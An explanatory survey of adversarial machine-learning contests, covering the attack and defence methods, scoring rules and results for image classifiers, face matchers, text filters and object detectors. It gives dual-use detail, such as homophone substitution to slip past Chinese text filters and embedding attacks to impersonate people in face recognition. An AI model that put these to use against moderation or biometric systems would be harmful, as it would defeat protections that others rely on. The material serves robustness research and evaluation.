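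On 5,000 contest images, Zhang and colleagues found that most of a photograph's energy lies in the low frequencies, while the energy of a PGD perturbation is spread almost evenly over all frequencies. The method relies on this difference. On a 299 × 299 pixel image, r = 32 would keep 65 × 65 of the 89,401 waves, or 4.7%, so an evenly spread perturbation would lose about 95% of its energy and the photograph would lose far less. A smaller r makes the defence more robust but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

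For adversarial training, the team used TRADES, a method that other researchers had published earlier that year. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f gives the classifier's probabilities, L is the cross-entropy loss and β sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. TRADES compares the prediction for the altered image with the classifier's own prediction for the original, not with the true label, which trains the classifier to give steady answers around each photograph.

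| Removal of high frequencies | Adversarial training | Several models with different r | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 2.04 |
| No | Yes | No | 9.99 |
| Yes | No | No | 14.97 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 19.05 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 19.75 |

Removing high frequencies raised the score more than adversarial training did, and it didn't require generating attacks during training. Using both raised the score by another four points, perhaps because they fix different weaknesses. The filter leaves only the low-frequency part of any perturbation, so adversarial training prepares the classifier for the changes the filter cannot remove. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker had wondered in their study of low-frequency attacks whether earlier adversarial training had sampled too few of these changes.

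The organisers tested the defence with black-box attacks, so the table does not show how it would fare against an attacker who knew about it. A perturbation made only of low frequencies passes through the filter unchanged. An attacker could make one by smoothing the gradient, as the CAAD winners did in 2018, or by computing the gradient through the filter. Zhang and colleagues made the filter differentiable because adversarial training needs gradients to pass through it, but a white-box attacker could use those gradients too.

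### The first phases of the Security AI Challenger Program

Tianchi listed a total prize fund of 2 million yuan on its page for the programme's sixth phase, which opened in January 2021, and said the organisers would change the models in each phase to simulate different situations. It gave no tasks, dates or winners for the five earlier phases, so the page does not show which of the contests on faces, ImageNet photographs and Chinese text came first.

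*Attack-ImageNet*, a short account by the contestants Equation and LayneH, describes the third-placed entry in a Tianchi contest on ImageNet photographs. It gives neither the entry's score nor a phase number. It cites a paper from November 2019, so it dates from that month or later.

Their entry used PGD with a decreasing step size. Its surrogates were adversarially trained networks that Facebook had released, including the feature-denoising models from the team that won CAAD's defence track in 2018. Within about two years of that win, attackers in this contest commonly used these models. The pair averaged the logits of several of them and made two changes to the loss.

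They combined a non-targeted loss with a targeted one. In its simplest form the attack would maximise

J(x′, y) − λ · J(x′, t)

where y is the true label, t is a chosen wrong label and λ sets the balance. The first term pushes the image away from the right answer, and the second gives it a definite wrong answer to move towards. Against an adversarially trained network, an attack with only the first term may lower the true label's score without any one rival overtaking it. An attack with only the second may waste effort on a label that is far away.

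They also summed the loss over resized and mirrored copies of the image, using several sizes. Xie and colleagues had attacked one randomly resized copy at each step. Using several copies at once gives a steadier gradient, but each extra copy needs its own gradient computation.

### Attacking a face matcher

A face recognition system has to handle people who were not in its training data, so it cannot choose from a fixed list of labels. Like FaceNet, it gives each photograph a list of numbers, called an embedding, and it treats two photographs as the same person if the similarity of their embeddings is above a threshold. The attacker has no true label to push down and works on the similarity directly:

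- In impersonation, the attacker raises the similarity between their own altered photograph and a photograph of the victim until it exceeds the threshold.
- In dodging, the attacker lowers the similarity between the altered photograph and another photograph of themselves until it falls below the threshold.

An attacker can succeed at impersonation or dodging without succeeding at both. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, with the attacker's at (1, 0) and the victim's at (0, 1). The system measures similarity by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and it declares a match above 0.5. If the attacker moves the embedding of their photograph to (0.8, 0.6), its similarity is 0.6 to the victim and 0.8 to the attacker, so the system matches it to both people. To dodge as well, the attacker has to move it further, for instance to (0.4, 0.92), where its similarity to the attacker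 is only 0.4. In a classifier, by contrast, one label's probability can rise only if others fall.

A higher threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. A bank that raised it to 0.7 would stop the impersonation in this example, but would also turn away more genuine customers.

Transfer attacks on face recognition, such as IYSWIM's attack on Amazon's service, can also fail because two networks trained on different faces may arrange people differently in their embeddings. A photograph altered to be close to the victim in one network's embedding may not be close in the other's. The problem was still open when *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2025) described an "urgent need" for better transfer.

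### Attacking a text classifier

Text can't be changed in tiny steps the way an image can, for example by moving a pixel's colour value from 100 to 101. A classifier converts each character or word to a list of numbers, and the attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along it almost never produces the numbers for another real character or word. The attacker therefore has to choose from a finite set of replacements and try combinations of them.

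A common approach is to first replace the characters that most affect the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier gives a three-character message a 0.95 probability of being abusive. The attacker hides each character in turn, and the probability falls to 0.93, 0.40 and 0.90. Hiding the second character lowers the probability most, so the attacker looks for a replacement for it first. If the classifier still labels the message abusive, the attacker moves on to the third.

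Chinese text can often be altered and still be understood, because many characters share a pronunciation and others look alike. A writer who wants to mention WeChat (微信) without triggering a filter can write 薇信, because 微 and 薇 sound the same. A classifier that has learned only the usual spelling may miss it.

Limiting the number of changed characters does not preserve a message's meaning as reliably as limiting pixel changes preserves an image's content, because one replaced character can reverse the meaning of a sentence while ten homophones may leave it clear. A text contest therefore needs people, or a separate measure of meaning, to judge whether the altered message has kept its meaning. Defenders can convert every character to its pronunciation before classifying the message, an option that image classifiers lack. This removes homophone attacks but confuses innocent words that sound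 alike.

### Hiding objects from detectors

The object detection contest was part of the AnalytiCup, the CIKM 2020 conference's data competition. The organisers provided two detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, and contestants tried to make them miss the objects in 1,000 images. The rules limited how many pixels an attacker could change, whereas the image classification contests had limited or penalised the size of each change.

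A detector gives a confidence score to each of thousands of candidate boxes in an image. It drops the boxes that score below a threshold, and where several overlap on the same object, it keeps only the one with the highest score. This makes hiding an object harder than changing a label. Suppose three overlapping boxes on a dog score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the threshold is 0.5. The detector reports only the first, but if the attacker lowers its score to 0.2, the detector reports the second instead. To hide the dog, the attacker has to bring all three scores below 0.5, so the loss has to cover every candidate box above the threshold.

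*DPAttack* (2020) describes an attack that spreads its few pixels over the object as thin shapes, either a grid of lines or a star with curved sides. With 200 pixels, an attacker can fill a square of about 14 by 14, or draw two lines that each cross an object 100 pixels wide. The lines reach far more of the features that the detector uses to recognise the object. The results for one version of the star were:

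| Detector | Success rate | Boxes left, compared with the original image | Pixels changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 96.2% | 2.76% | 0.89% | 1,515 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.4% | 12.3% | 1.05% | 1,241 |

These figures roughly fit a rule that gives each image

(2 − a/2) · (1 − b)

points, where a is the percentage of pixels changed and b is the share of boxes left. Over 1,000 images this comes to 1,512 for YOLOv4 and 1,294 for Faster R-CNN. The formula is an inference from the two results, and multiplying averages can only approximate a score computed image by image. If it is right, an attacker who cut the changed pixels from 2% to 1% would gain as long as the attack still removed more than two thirds of the boxes it had removed before. As in the 2019 contest, the best attack would then be a small one that sometimes failed.

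Faster R-CNN was harder to fool with most of the shapes. *DPAttack* attributes this to two aspects of the detector's design. Each internal feature depends on a smaller area of the image, so a few altered pixels affect fewer features. The detector also pools many features from a region before classifying it, so the unaffected features can outweigh the others.

*Fooling Object Detectors* (2021) gives another reason, specific to the contest. The organisers' Faster R-CNN had a low confidence threshold, so it reported even weak detections, and attackers had to change more pixels to suppress them all. On 100 test images, the score against Faster R-CNN improved as the pixel limit rose, while the score against YOLOv4 stayed at around 53. The best number of pixels therefore depended on the detector, but each submitted image had to work against both.

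That team added the two detectors' losses together to attack both at once. For its submission, it ran 800 steps on each of the 1,000 images at several pixel limits and kept the result that worked best on the detectors it had. *DPAttack* also reports an ensemble that takes the highest-scoring version of each image from all its patch shapes. Picking the best of several attempts cannot lower the score on the known detectors, but it could lower the score on an unseen one, and the final stage of the contest included an unseen detector. *Fooling Object Detectors* describes an attempt to make its attack more general for that stage.

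*Object Hider* (2020) proposes two ways of choosing which pixels to alter, one based on a heatmap and the other on a consensus. A heatmap marks the parts of the image that contribute most to a detection, so an attacker with a strict limit on altered pixels can concentrate them there. Wu and colleagues restricted their changes to part of each product photograph for the same reason.

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites *DPAttack*, one of the contest's detection attacks, as a CIKM workshop paper. It also cites a 2021 method for refining adversarial patches.

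## CVPR 2021: white-box attacks on adversarially trained models

A defence's robust accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly under attack. The measured value is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. TSAIL and Alibaba Security held their CVPR 2021 contest to find attacks that measure robustness more accurately, and limited how much computation each attack could use.

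### Thirty models and a limit on passes

Teams submitted the source code of a non-targeted attack, and the organisers ran it on ARES, Tsinghua's software for testing robustness. The code could read a model's logits and compute gradients from them, but could not use the model's inner layers.

The organisers, Dong and colleagues, chose only adversarially trained models. These were the strongest defences known, their predictions do not vary at random, and an attacker can always compute their gradients. This excluded the defences that are hardest to test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) had recently broken 13 published defences of many kinds, but no single strategy would have broken them all. They concluded that testing a new defence always requires an attack adapted to it by hand. The contest asked for general attacks, so it made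 sense to use defences on which they can work.

| Stage | Teams | Target models | Images from each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,600 | 15 public | 1,000 |
| 2 | Best 100 | 15 secret | The same 1,000 |
| Final | Best 20, with up to two entries each | The same 15 secret | 10,000 |

Each set of 15 models had 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers and two ImageNet classifiers. Attacks could change CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 and ImageNet images by up to 4/255. One of the secret models was a feature-denoising network from the team that won CAAD's defence track in 2018. Seven others, including five from a single study, came from papers by members of TSAIL, so the average score depends heavily on how one group trains its models.

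An attack's score was the average share of images that the 15 models mislabelled, including images they would have mislabelled without the attack. A team that submitted unaltered images would have scored the models' ordinary error rate, which is usually between 10% and 20% for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The organisers limited each attack to an average of 100 backward passes and 200 forward passes per image. A forward pass runs the classifier to get its scores, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Each backward pass also counted as a forward pass. The whole run had to finish within three hours on an Nvidia V100 graphics card, and plain PGD with 100 steps took less than two hours. AutoAttack would have exceeded these limits, since it can use about 8,300 forward passes on a single image.

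### The tenth of the images that decided the ranking

The team S3L, from ShanghaiTech University, ran a simple PGD attack on the models and found that, for each one, the attack succeeded easily on about 50% of the images and almost never on about 40%. Teams could gain an advantage only on the remaining 10%, where adversarial examples took many steps to find.

Because the limit applied to the average number of backward passes per image, a team could use fewer on some images and more on others. Suppose an attack has 100,000 passes for 1,000 images. If it succeeds on 500 easy images after five passes each and stops after ten passes on each of 400 hopeless ones, it has used 6,500 passes. That leaves 935 for each of the other 100 images, compared with 100 if the passes were divided equally among all the images.

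S3L recognised hopeless images with what it called an outside-inside attack:

1. Attack the image for five steps with twice the permitted budget.
2. If the image still has its correct label, abandon it.
3. Otherwise, clip the changes to the permitted budget.
4. If the image still fools the classifier, the attack is finished. If not, continue with a full attack.

If an attack fails on an image at twice the perturbation budget, the image probably has no adversarial example within the normal budget. This is not guaranteed, but S3L estimated that the test wrongly excluded about one image in 10,000. Abandoning 40% of the images after five passes instead of 100 saves an average of 38 passes per image, more than a third of the 100-pass limit.

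The winning team, green hand, from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, ranked the images by loss. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of its method. The loss is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the true label, as in the attack by Qin and colleagues, so it becomes positive once the attack succeeds. At each restart, the program sorts the remaining images by loss and abandons those with the lowest. The share abandoned starts at zero, rises by ten percentage points per restart to 90%, and ends at 97%.

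Liu and colleagues chose this rule after running 2,000-step attacks on five models. After 100 steps, the images that would eventually be misclassified were in the top 60% by loss, and later they were within the top 5%. An attack can therefore safely drop more images as it goes on. In the contest, green hand used 17 restarts of 10 to 60 steps each. If the restarts lengthened evenly, an image that stayed until the end received about 600 steps.

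BalaBala2020, which came sixth, stopped attacking an image only once it had fooled the model, and gave the hardest images more steps. The team also added up the changes it had made to different images and used spare forward passes to try the result on others, which needs no gradient.

### Better starting points

A PGD run can get stuck, so attackers usually restart it several times from random points within the perturbation budget. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* that these points differ in their pixels but hardly at all in their logits, the classifier's output scores. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits of two random starting points was 0.38. Their method, output-diversified initialisation, increased it to 6.41.

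The method takes these steps before each restart:

1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. Call the list of weights w.
2. Multiply each logit by its weight and add up the results, which gives w · f(x).
3. Change every colour value in the direction that raises this sum, by a step η that is usually the whole budget, and clip the result:

   x ← Clip(x + η · sign(∇ₓ(w · f(x))))

4. Repeat step 3 once, and start PGD from the resulting image.

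If the classes are cat, dog and truck, a photograph of a cat might get the weights −0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. The first restart then begins from an image with a higher score for "dog". If the next weights are −0.2, −0.6 and 0.8, the second restart begins from an image with a higher score for "truck". The PGD steps that follow use the ordinary loss.

Tashiro and colleagues compared attacks with the same total number of steps, including the two extra ones. Robust accuracy fell from 46.06% to 44.45% on a CIFAR-10 model and from 43.5% to 42.3% on the feature-denoising ResNet-152, a type of network later included among the secret targets. A longer version of the attack lowered robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 model to 44.00% with 3,000 steps per image, while the best earlier attack used 180,000 steps to reach 44.03%.

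Liu and colleagues tested whether all directions w were equally useful by attacking 11 defended models with 50 restarts each and keeping the weights that led to success. In some models, these weights tended to be negative for the true label and positive for the label that replaced it, as expected. In others, the weight for the true label tended to be positive, so successful restarts tended to begin by making the classifier more confident in the true label. They suspected that gradient masking in those models was the reason.

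Their program chooses every weight at random only in the first restart. It then adds up the weights from the successful attacks for each class and keeps the sign of each total. In later restarts, the true label's weight comes from the range −0.5 to 0.1 if its total was negative and from −0.1 to 0.5 if it was positive. One other class, chosen at random, gets a weight of 0.8 with the sign of its total, and the remaining weights stay random.

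The bias lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on most models, compared with unbiased starts using the same number of steps. The drop was larger on a few models where the attacks gave very different results. For a model trained with adversarial interpolation, accuracy fell from 42.5% to 40.0%. When the researchers reversed the bias, accuracy rose to 55.5%, so the starting direction evidently matters a great deal on such a model.

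The winner also reduced the step size during every restart:

ηᵢ = ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(π · (i mod T) / T)) + η_min

Here i is the step number and T is the number of steps in the restart. With η_max = 8 and η_min close to zero, the step size is 8 at the start, 4 halfway through and about 1.2 three quarters of the way through. The large early steps move the image quickly across the permitted range, and the smaller later steps bring it close to a maximum of the loss.

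**Real images as targets.** BorderLine, the team in fourth place, thought that random weights could point towards combinations of scores that no photograph would produce. It took another image from the data at each restart and moved the starting image so that its logits resembled those of the other image. The measure of resemblance was the cosine similarity:

f(x) · f(x_target) / (‖f(x)‖₂ · ‖f(x_target)‖₂)

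The team used two steps for this and 18 for PGD. The PGD step size was twice the budget for the first five steps and a quarter of the budget after that.

### A loss that keeps its gradient

The second-place team, UM-SIAT (Yunrui Yu and Xitong Gao), replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with one from *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021). The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the true label's probability approaches 1, much as it does with the chosen label in the targeted attacks that Zhao and colleagues studied.

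Suppose the logits are 120 for the true label and 10 and 0 for the others. The runner-up's probability is about e⁻¹¹⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and PGD cannot update the image. Dividing every logit by 10 would leave each image's label unchanged, so this classifier is no more robust than one with logits of 12, 1 and 0. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence on which almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

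Yu and colleagues divide the logits z by the true label's lead:

L(z, y) = CE(z / (z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ), y)

CE is the cross-entropy loss. In the example, the lead is 110 and the logits become 1.09, 0.09 and 0. The true label's probability is then 0.59, so the gradient is large enough to follow. Multiplying all the original logits by ten would not change these values.

The program presumably treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the lead after division would always be 1, and its gradient would be zero.

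AutoAttack uses a different loss for the same problem, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR(z, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it is −110/120, or −0.92, at any scale. The main difference is that Yu and colleagues' loss takes every class into account.

The UM-SIAT program also chose its tactics for each model automatically. It ran a ten-step attack with the new loss, then targeted the three most likely wrong labels. If accuracy dropped sharply in the second phase, the program divided its remaining steps among the nine most likely wrong labels. Otherwise, it used them all on the non-targeted loss.

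The full LAFEAT attack trains a small classifier on the features of each inner layer, then uses a mixture of that classifier's loss and the final output's loss to guide its search. The rules did not allow this, so the second-placed entry had to leave it out. In Yu and colleagues' tests of different combinations, using the inner layers always brought the largest gain.

### What the scores show

BorderLine recorded how its score on the public models rose as it improved the attack:

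| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 |
| With output-diversified starts | 51.76 |
| With a different target label at each restart | 52.09 |
| With momentum | 52.23 |
| With real images in place of random directions | 52.40 |

Diversified starts account for 5.58 of the 6.22 points. Some of this probably came from a few models on which plain PGD does badly. In Yu and colleagues' tests, one public model trained with feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, kept 69.0% accuracy against PGD but only 36.6% against AutoAttack. A gap of that size on one model in 15 would move the average by about two points.

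The six best teams finished close together:

| Team | Main idea | Public models | Secret models, stage 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | Biased starts, abandoning hopeless images | 52.53 | 50.93 | 51.104 |
| UM-SIAT | Rescaled loss | 52.39 | 50.65 | 50.961 |
| S3L | Outside-inside test | 52.13 | 50.56 | 50.955 |
| BorderLine | Real images as targets | 52.40 | 50.69 | 50.895 |
| Kanra | Many very short restarts | 52.18 | 50.65 | 50.888 |
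| BalaBala2020 | More steps for harder images | 51.89 | 50.55 | 50.887 |

The final scores of first and sixth place differ by 0.217 points, or about 22 images in every 10,000 per model. The winner, Green hand, finished about 14 images per 10,000 ahead of the second team. It also led in all three stages, so its advantage was probably real.

The order of the other five is much less meaningful. Their scores lie within 0.074 points, about seven images in 10,000, and their order changed between stages. In Tashiro and colleagues' tests, the result of a comparable attack on one CIFAR-10 model varied by about 0.02 points between runs. Averaging over 15 models would reduce this to roughly 0.005, which is still larger than the 0.001 gap between fifth and sixth place. Dong and colleagues published no repeated runs. The size of the final test is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues write that it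 used 1,000 ImageNet images rather than 10,000.

Such close scores suggest that the attacks had found most of the adversarial examples they could find on these models within the limit. They are weaker evidence that no others exist, because the teams could have missed the same images. Five of the six started from output-diversified initialisation or a variant, and all six followed gradients computed from the logits. S3L pointed out that verification software can prove an image has no adversarial example within the budget, but the rules allowed only gradients.

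### Adaptive Auto Attack and the ARES benchmark

After the contest, Dong and colleagues turned the results into a public benchmark on the ARES site. The benchmark tested defences against the five best entries and three standard 100-step attacks, and users could upload their own attacks and defences.

Green hand's method had a longer life as Adaptive Auto Attack, which Liu and colleagues tested on nearly 50 defences, all with the same settings by their account. They compared it with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn:

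- A version of PGD that sets its own step size, with cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
- The same attack with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, also with nine targets.
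- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of each image.

The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences under each attack, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The contest used all five training methods for its targets. The LAFEAT column comes from Yu and colleagues' longest runs and the others from Liu and colleagues. Both groups report the same accuracy on unaltered images, so they apparently tested the same models.

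| Defence | Reported by its developers | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04% | 60.55% | 60.04% | 59.98% | 59.94% |
| Pre-training | 57.40% | 56.43% | 54.92% | 54.76% | 54.74% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 54.02% | 53.08% | 53.01% | 52.94% |
| Misclassification-aware training | 65.04% | 58.09% | 56.29% | 56.20% | 56.07% |
| Feature scattering | 60.60% | 54.63% | 36.62% | 36.31% | 35.94% |

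On the first four defences, three very different strong attacks give accuracies within about 0.2 points of each other. Because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free method and LAFEAT uses the model's inner layers, this is better evidence than the contest scores that the measured accuracies are close to the true ones. The results differ more on feature scattering, where plain PGD overstates accuracy by 18 points.

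Adaptive Auto Attack lowered the measured accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points on average compared with AutoAttack, so its main benefit is speed. On average, AutoAttack used 10.4 times as many forward passes and 5.4 times as many backward passes. On one large CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack needed about 5,100 forward and 1,290 backward passes per image, while Adaptive Auto Attack needed about 450 and 220. The published version therefore uses more than twice the contest's limit of 100 backward passes.

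Much of the saving in forward passes comes from omitting Square Attack. On the same model, about 66% of images survived AutoAttack. Square Attack tries 5,000 versions of each, which accounts for nearly two thirds of AutoAttack's forward passes. Omitting Square Attack also removes the check that does not depend on gradients.

The speed advantage was smaller on feature scattering and two other models with unreliable gradients, where Adaptive Auto Attack used about 2.7 times fewer forward passes. It used more than 5 million backward passes on each of these three models, compared with 2.2 million on the large model, even though fewer images survived the attack. This is hard to reconcile with the single set of settings that Liu and colleagues describe, so they may have run the attack for longer on these three.

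### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The contest's winning method has not replaced AutoAttack, which researchers still use as the standard test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also uses it, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 images per model at several budgets. Croce and Hein had presented it more modestly, as a "minimal test" that every new defence should pass.

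To allow for stronger attacks, RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy for each defence next to the AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains. Fixed-step PGD is also still used, although *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that PGD results depend heavily on the attack's settings.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, also studied the contest's question of how best to use a limited number of passes. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes to whichever attack gives the largest improvement per pass. They built sets of attacks with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, counting both forward and backward passes. The contest's limit was 300 by the same count. They chose the sets using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others.

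They scored each attack out of 100 by how close it came to the best result in their pool of attacks. For changes limited per colour value, as in the contest, AutoAttack scored between 98.3 and 99.7 on the 13 defences. The new set with 12,000 passes scored between 99.1 and 99.9, and it matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the defences. AutoAttack is therefore close to the strongest attacks in that pool, which did not include Adaptive Auto Attack or LAFEAT.

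Scionis and colleagues object more strongly to testing at a single budget. One model can be more robust than another at 4/255 but less robust at a larger budget. When they varied the budget, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking. The contest scores have the same limitation because the organisers used only one budget per dataset.

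## CVPR 2021: unrestricted attacks on ImageNet

The other CVPR 2021 contest let teams alter ImageNet photographs in any way and by any amount, as long as people still saw the same object. Su (2021), who invited entries on behalf of the organisers in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*, called it the world's first online contest with no limit on the scale of the perturbation.

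*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already set out rules for a contest with no limit on how much an image could be changed, in which human judges would decide what each altered image showed. Attackers in that contest had white-box access to the defences, whereas Alibaba Security and Tsinghua hid their target models, so their entrants had to rely on attacks that transferred from other models.

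### Three stages with hidden targets

The organisers, Chen and colleagues, chose 15,000 ImageNet photographs, 15 from each of the 1,000 classes. They kept only photographs that the target models labelled correctly, so a team that submitted unaltered images would have scored zero.

| Stage | Photographs | Target models | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000, given to the teams | EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101, Inception V4 | Machine |
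| 2, lasting seven days | Another 5,000, given to the teams | EfficientNet-L2, ViT-Large, ResNeSt-269 | Machine |
| Final | 5,000 that the teams never saw | Not published | People |

In the first two stages, the targets cropped, padded and blurred each image before classifying it.

The second set of targets was meant to be harder to fool. It included ViT-Large, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and relates them to one another through self-attention. Most classifiers of the time used convolution. Liu, Zhang and Zhang, the team that won the contest, found in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) that adversarial examples transferred much more easily from vision transformers to convolutional networks than the other way round.

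Tianchi updated its leaderboard every hour, so teams got some feedback from the hidden models, but only as a single score for all 5,000 images. At five submissions a day, a team had at most 35 attempts in the second stage.

The ten teams with the best second-stage scores reached the final. Experts chose ten more from the teams ranked below them, in an anonymous selection. Chen and colleagues say in one place that these ten came from ranks 11 to 30, and in another that they came from ranks 11 to 50. Finalists submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on the private photographs, so nobody could adjust individual images by hand. The winner received $20,000.

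### The machine score

In the first two stages, a program computed each team's score as

S = 100 · ASR · √(1 − min(FID, 200) / 200) · √(1 − 2 · (LPIPS − 0.2))

ASR is the attack success rate, written as a fraction. FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares the set of altered images with the set of originals. It uses the internal responses of an Inception network and is zero when the two sets have the same average responses and spread. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares each altered image with its original using the responses of another network, VGG. The program raised any LPIPS below 0.2 to 0.2 and lowered any above 0.7 to 0.7.

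An attack that succeeds on 80% of the images, with an FID of 20 and an LPIPS of 0.30, has an FID term of √0.9, or 0.949, and an LPIPS term of √0.8, or 0.894. Its score is 100 · 0.80 · 0.949 · 0.894 = 67.9.

Raising the success rate to 90% without changing how the images looked would increase the team's score to 76.4, and reducing LPIPS to 0.2 with the success rate still at 80% would increase it to 75.9. Ten percentage points of success therefore added about as much to the score as removing all the visible change that the LPIPS term counted. Reducing LPIPS below 0.2 did not raise the score further, and an LPIPS of 0.7 made the score zero whatever the success rate.

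The LPIPS term also kept contestants from scoring well by submitting photographs found online that classifiers are known to mislabel. FID might not have penalised such photographs much, because they look natural, but each would differ completely from the photograph it replaced.

### Five annotators for each image

In the final, people replaced the two image measures. They judged only the images that had fooled the target model. Five annotators saw each altered image together with its original and answered two questions:

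- Does the image still show the same thing? The majority decided. The image received S_s = 1 if its meaning had survived and 0 if it had not.
- How good is its quality? Each annotator chose one of five levels, and the average of the five marks was S_q.

A team's total was

Σ S_s · S_q / 5

over all the images that fooled the target. Suppose four of the five annotators agree that an altered panda is still a panda, and they mark its quality 4, 3, 3, 4 and 3. The average is 3.4, so the image earns 0.68 points. If three annotators had said that the meaning had changed, it would have earned nothing. A perfect entry would have scored 5,000.

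The published description numbers the quality levels from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), under which the formula would give higher scores to worse images. The annotators must have used the reverse order, because Liu and colleagues treat a higher mark as better.

This rule rewarded the product of success rate and image quality. An attack that made small changes, fooled the target on 60% of images and earned an average quality mark of 4 would average 0.48 points per image. One that made larger changes and succeeded on 80% of images with an average mark of 2.8 would average 0.45. As in Alibaba's 2019 contest, altering an image more than necessary lowered the score.

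### The winner's budget for each image

The winning team, AdvRandom, consisted of Fangcheng Liu and Chao Zhang of Peking University and Hongyang Zhang of the University of Waterloo. Liu's code page for *GA-Attack* uses the name Equationliu, which suggests that he was also the "Equation" who came third in an earlier Tianchi contest on ImageNet.

The team's attack combined momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, all of which contestants had used since 2018. The new part was the choice of budget. The program had two ensembles of eight public classifiers each, one for training and one for validation, and worked through each photograph as follows:

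1. Attack the training models with a budget of 4.
2. Show the altered image to the validation models and read off the probability they give to the true label.
3. If the probability is below 0.01, stop and submit the image.
4. Otherwise, raise the budget to the next value in the list 6, 8, 12, 16, 32, 64 and attack again.

For example, the validation models might give a photograph of a panda a 0.71 probability of being a panda at a budget of 4, 0.22 at 6 and 0.006 at 8. The program would then submit the image with a budget of 8. A photograph that needs more change might get a budget of up to 32.

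The training models are unsuitable for this decision. The attack follows their gradients, so it may fool them at the smallest budget without fooling any other model. The validation models are not used to compute the changes, which makes them almost as independent of the attack as the hidden target. Developers test a classifier on photographs it was not trained on for the same reason. The threshold of 0.01 adds a margin, because a classifier usually changes its label well before the true label's probability falls to 1%.

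Choosing a budget for each photograph suited the final, as an invented example with two photographs shows. The easy photograph fools the target at a budget of 4, with a quality mark of 4.5. The hard one needs a budget of 16, which lowers the quality mark of either photograph to 2.5. A fixed budget of 4 fools the target once and earns 0.9 points, while a fixed budget of 16 fools it twice and earns 1.0. Using 4 for the easy photograph and 16 for the hard one earns 1.4.

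### Weights on frequencies

GoodAdv, a team that included members of TSAIL, came second with a method that had no pixel budget. It applied the Fourier transform F, which Zhang and colleagues had used for defence in 2019. The attack multiplies each wave's coefficient, or strength, by a weight and converts the result back into pixels:

x′ = F⁻¹(W ⊙ F(x))

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The program adjusted the weights W by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. Multiplication can only strengthen or weaken waves that are already in the photograph, so a wave with a coefficient of zero stays at zero.

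To keep the images natural, GoodAdv used the same weights for the red, green and blue channels, which preserves the balance between the colours in each wave. For example, a weight of 1.2 turns a wave's coefficients of 10, 8 and 4 in the three channels into 12, 9.6 and 4.8. The team also changed the weights of high frequencies faster than those of low ones, because people are less sensitive to fine detail.

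That second choice conflicts with the low-frequency results of Sharma, Ding and Brubaker. The targets also blurred their inputs, which would have weakened high-frequency changes. This may be why GoodAdv fooled the first-stage targets on only 46.08% of images, the lowest rate among the eventual top five.

### A loss that counts visible change

DemiguiseWoo, in third place, put image quality into the loss itself:

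L = J(x′, y) + λ · LPIPS(x′, x) + φ · MSE(x′, x)

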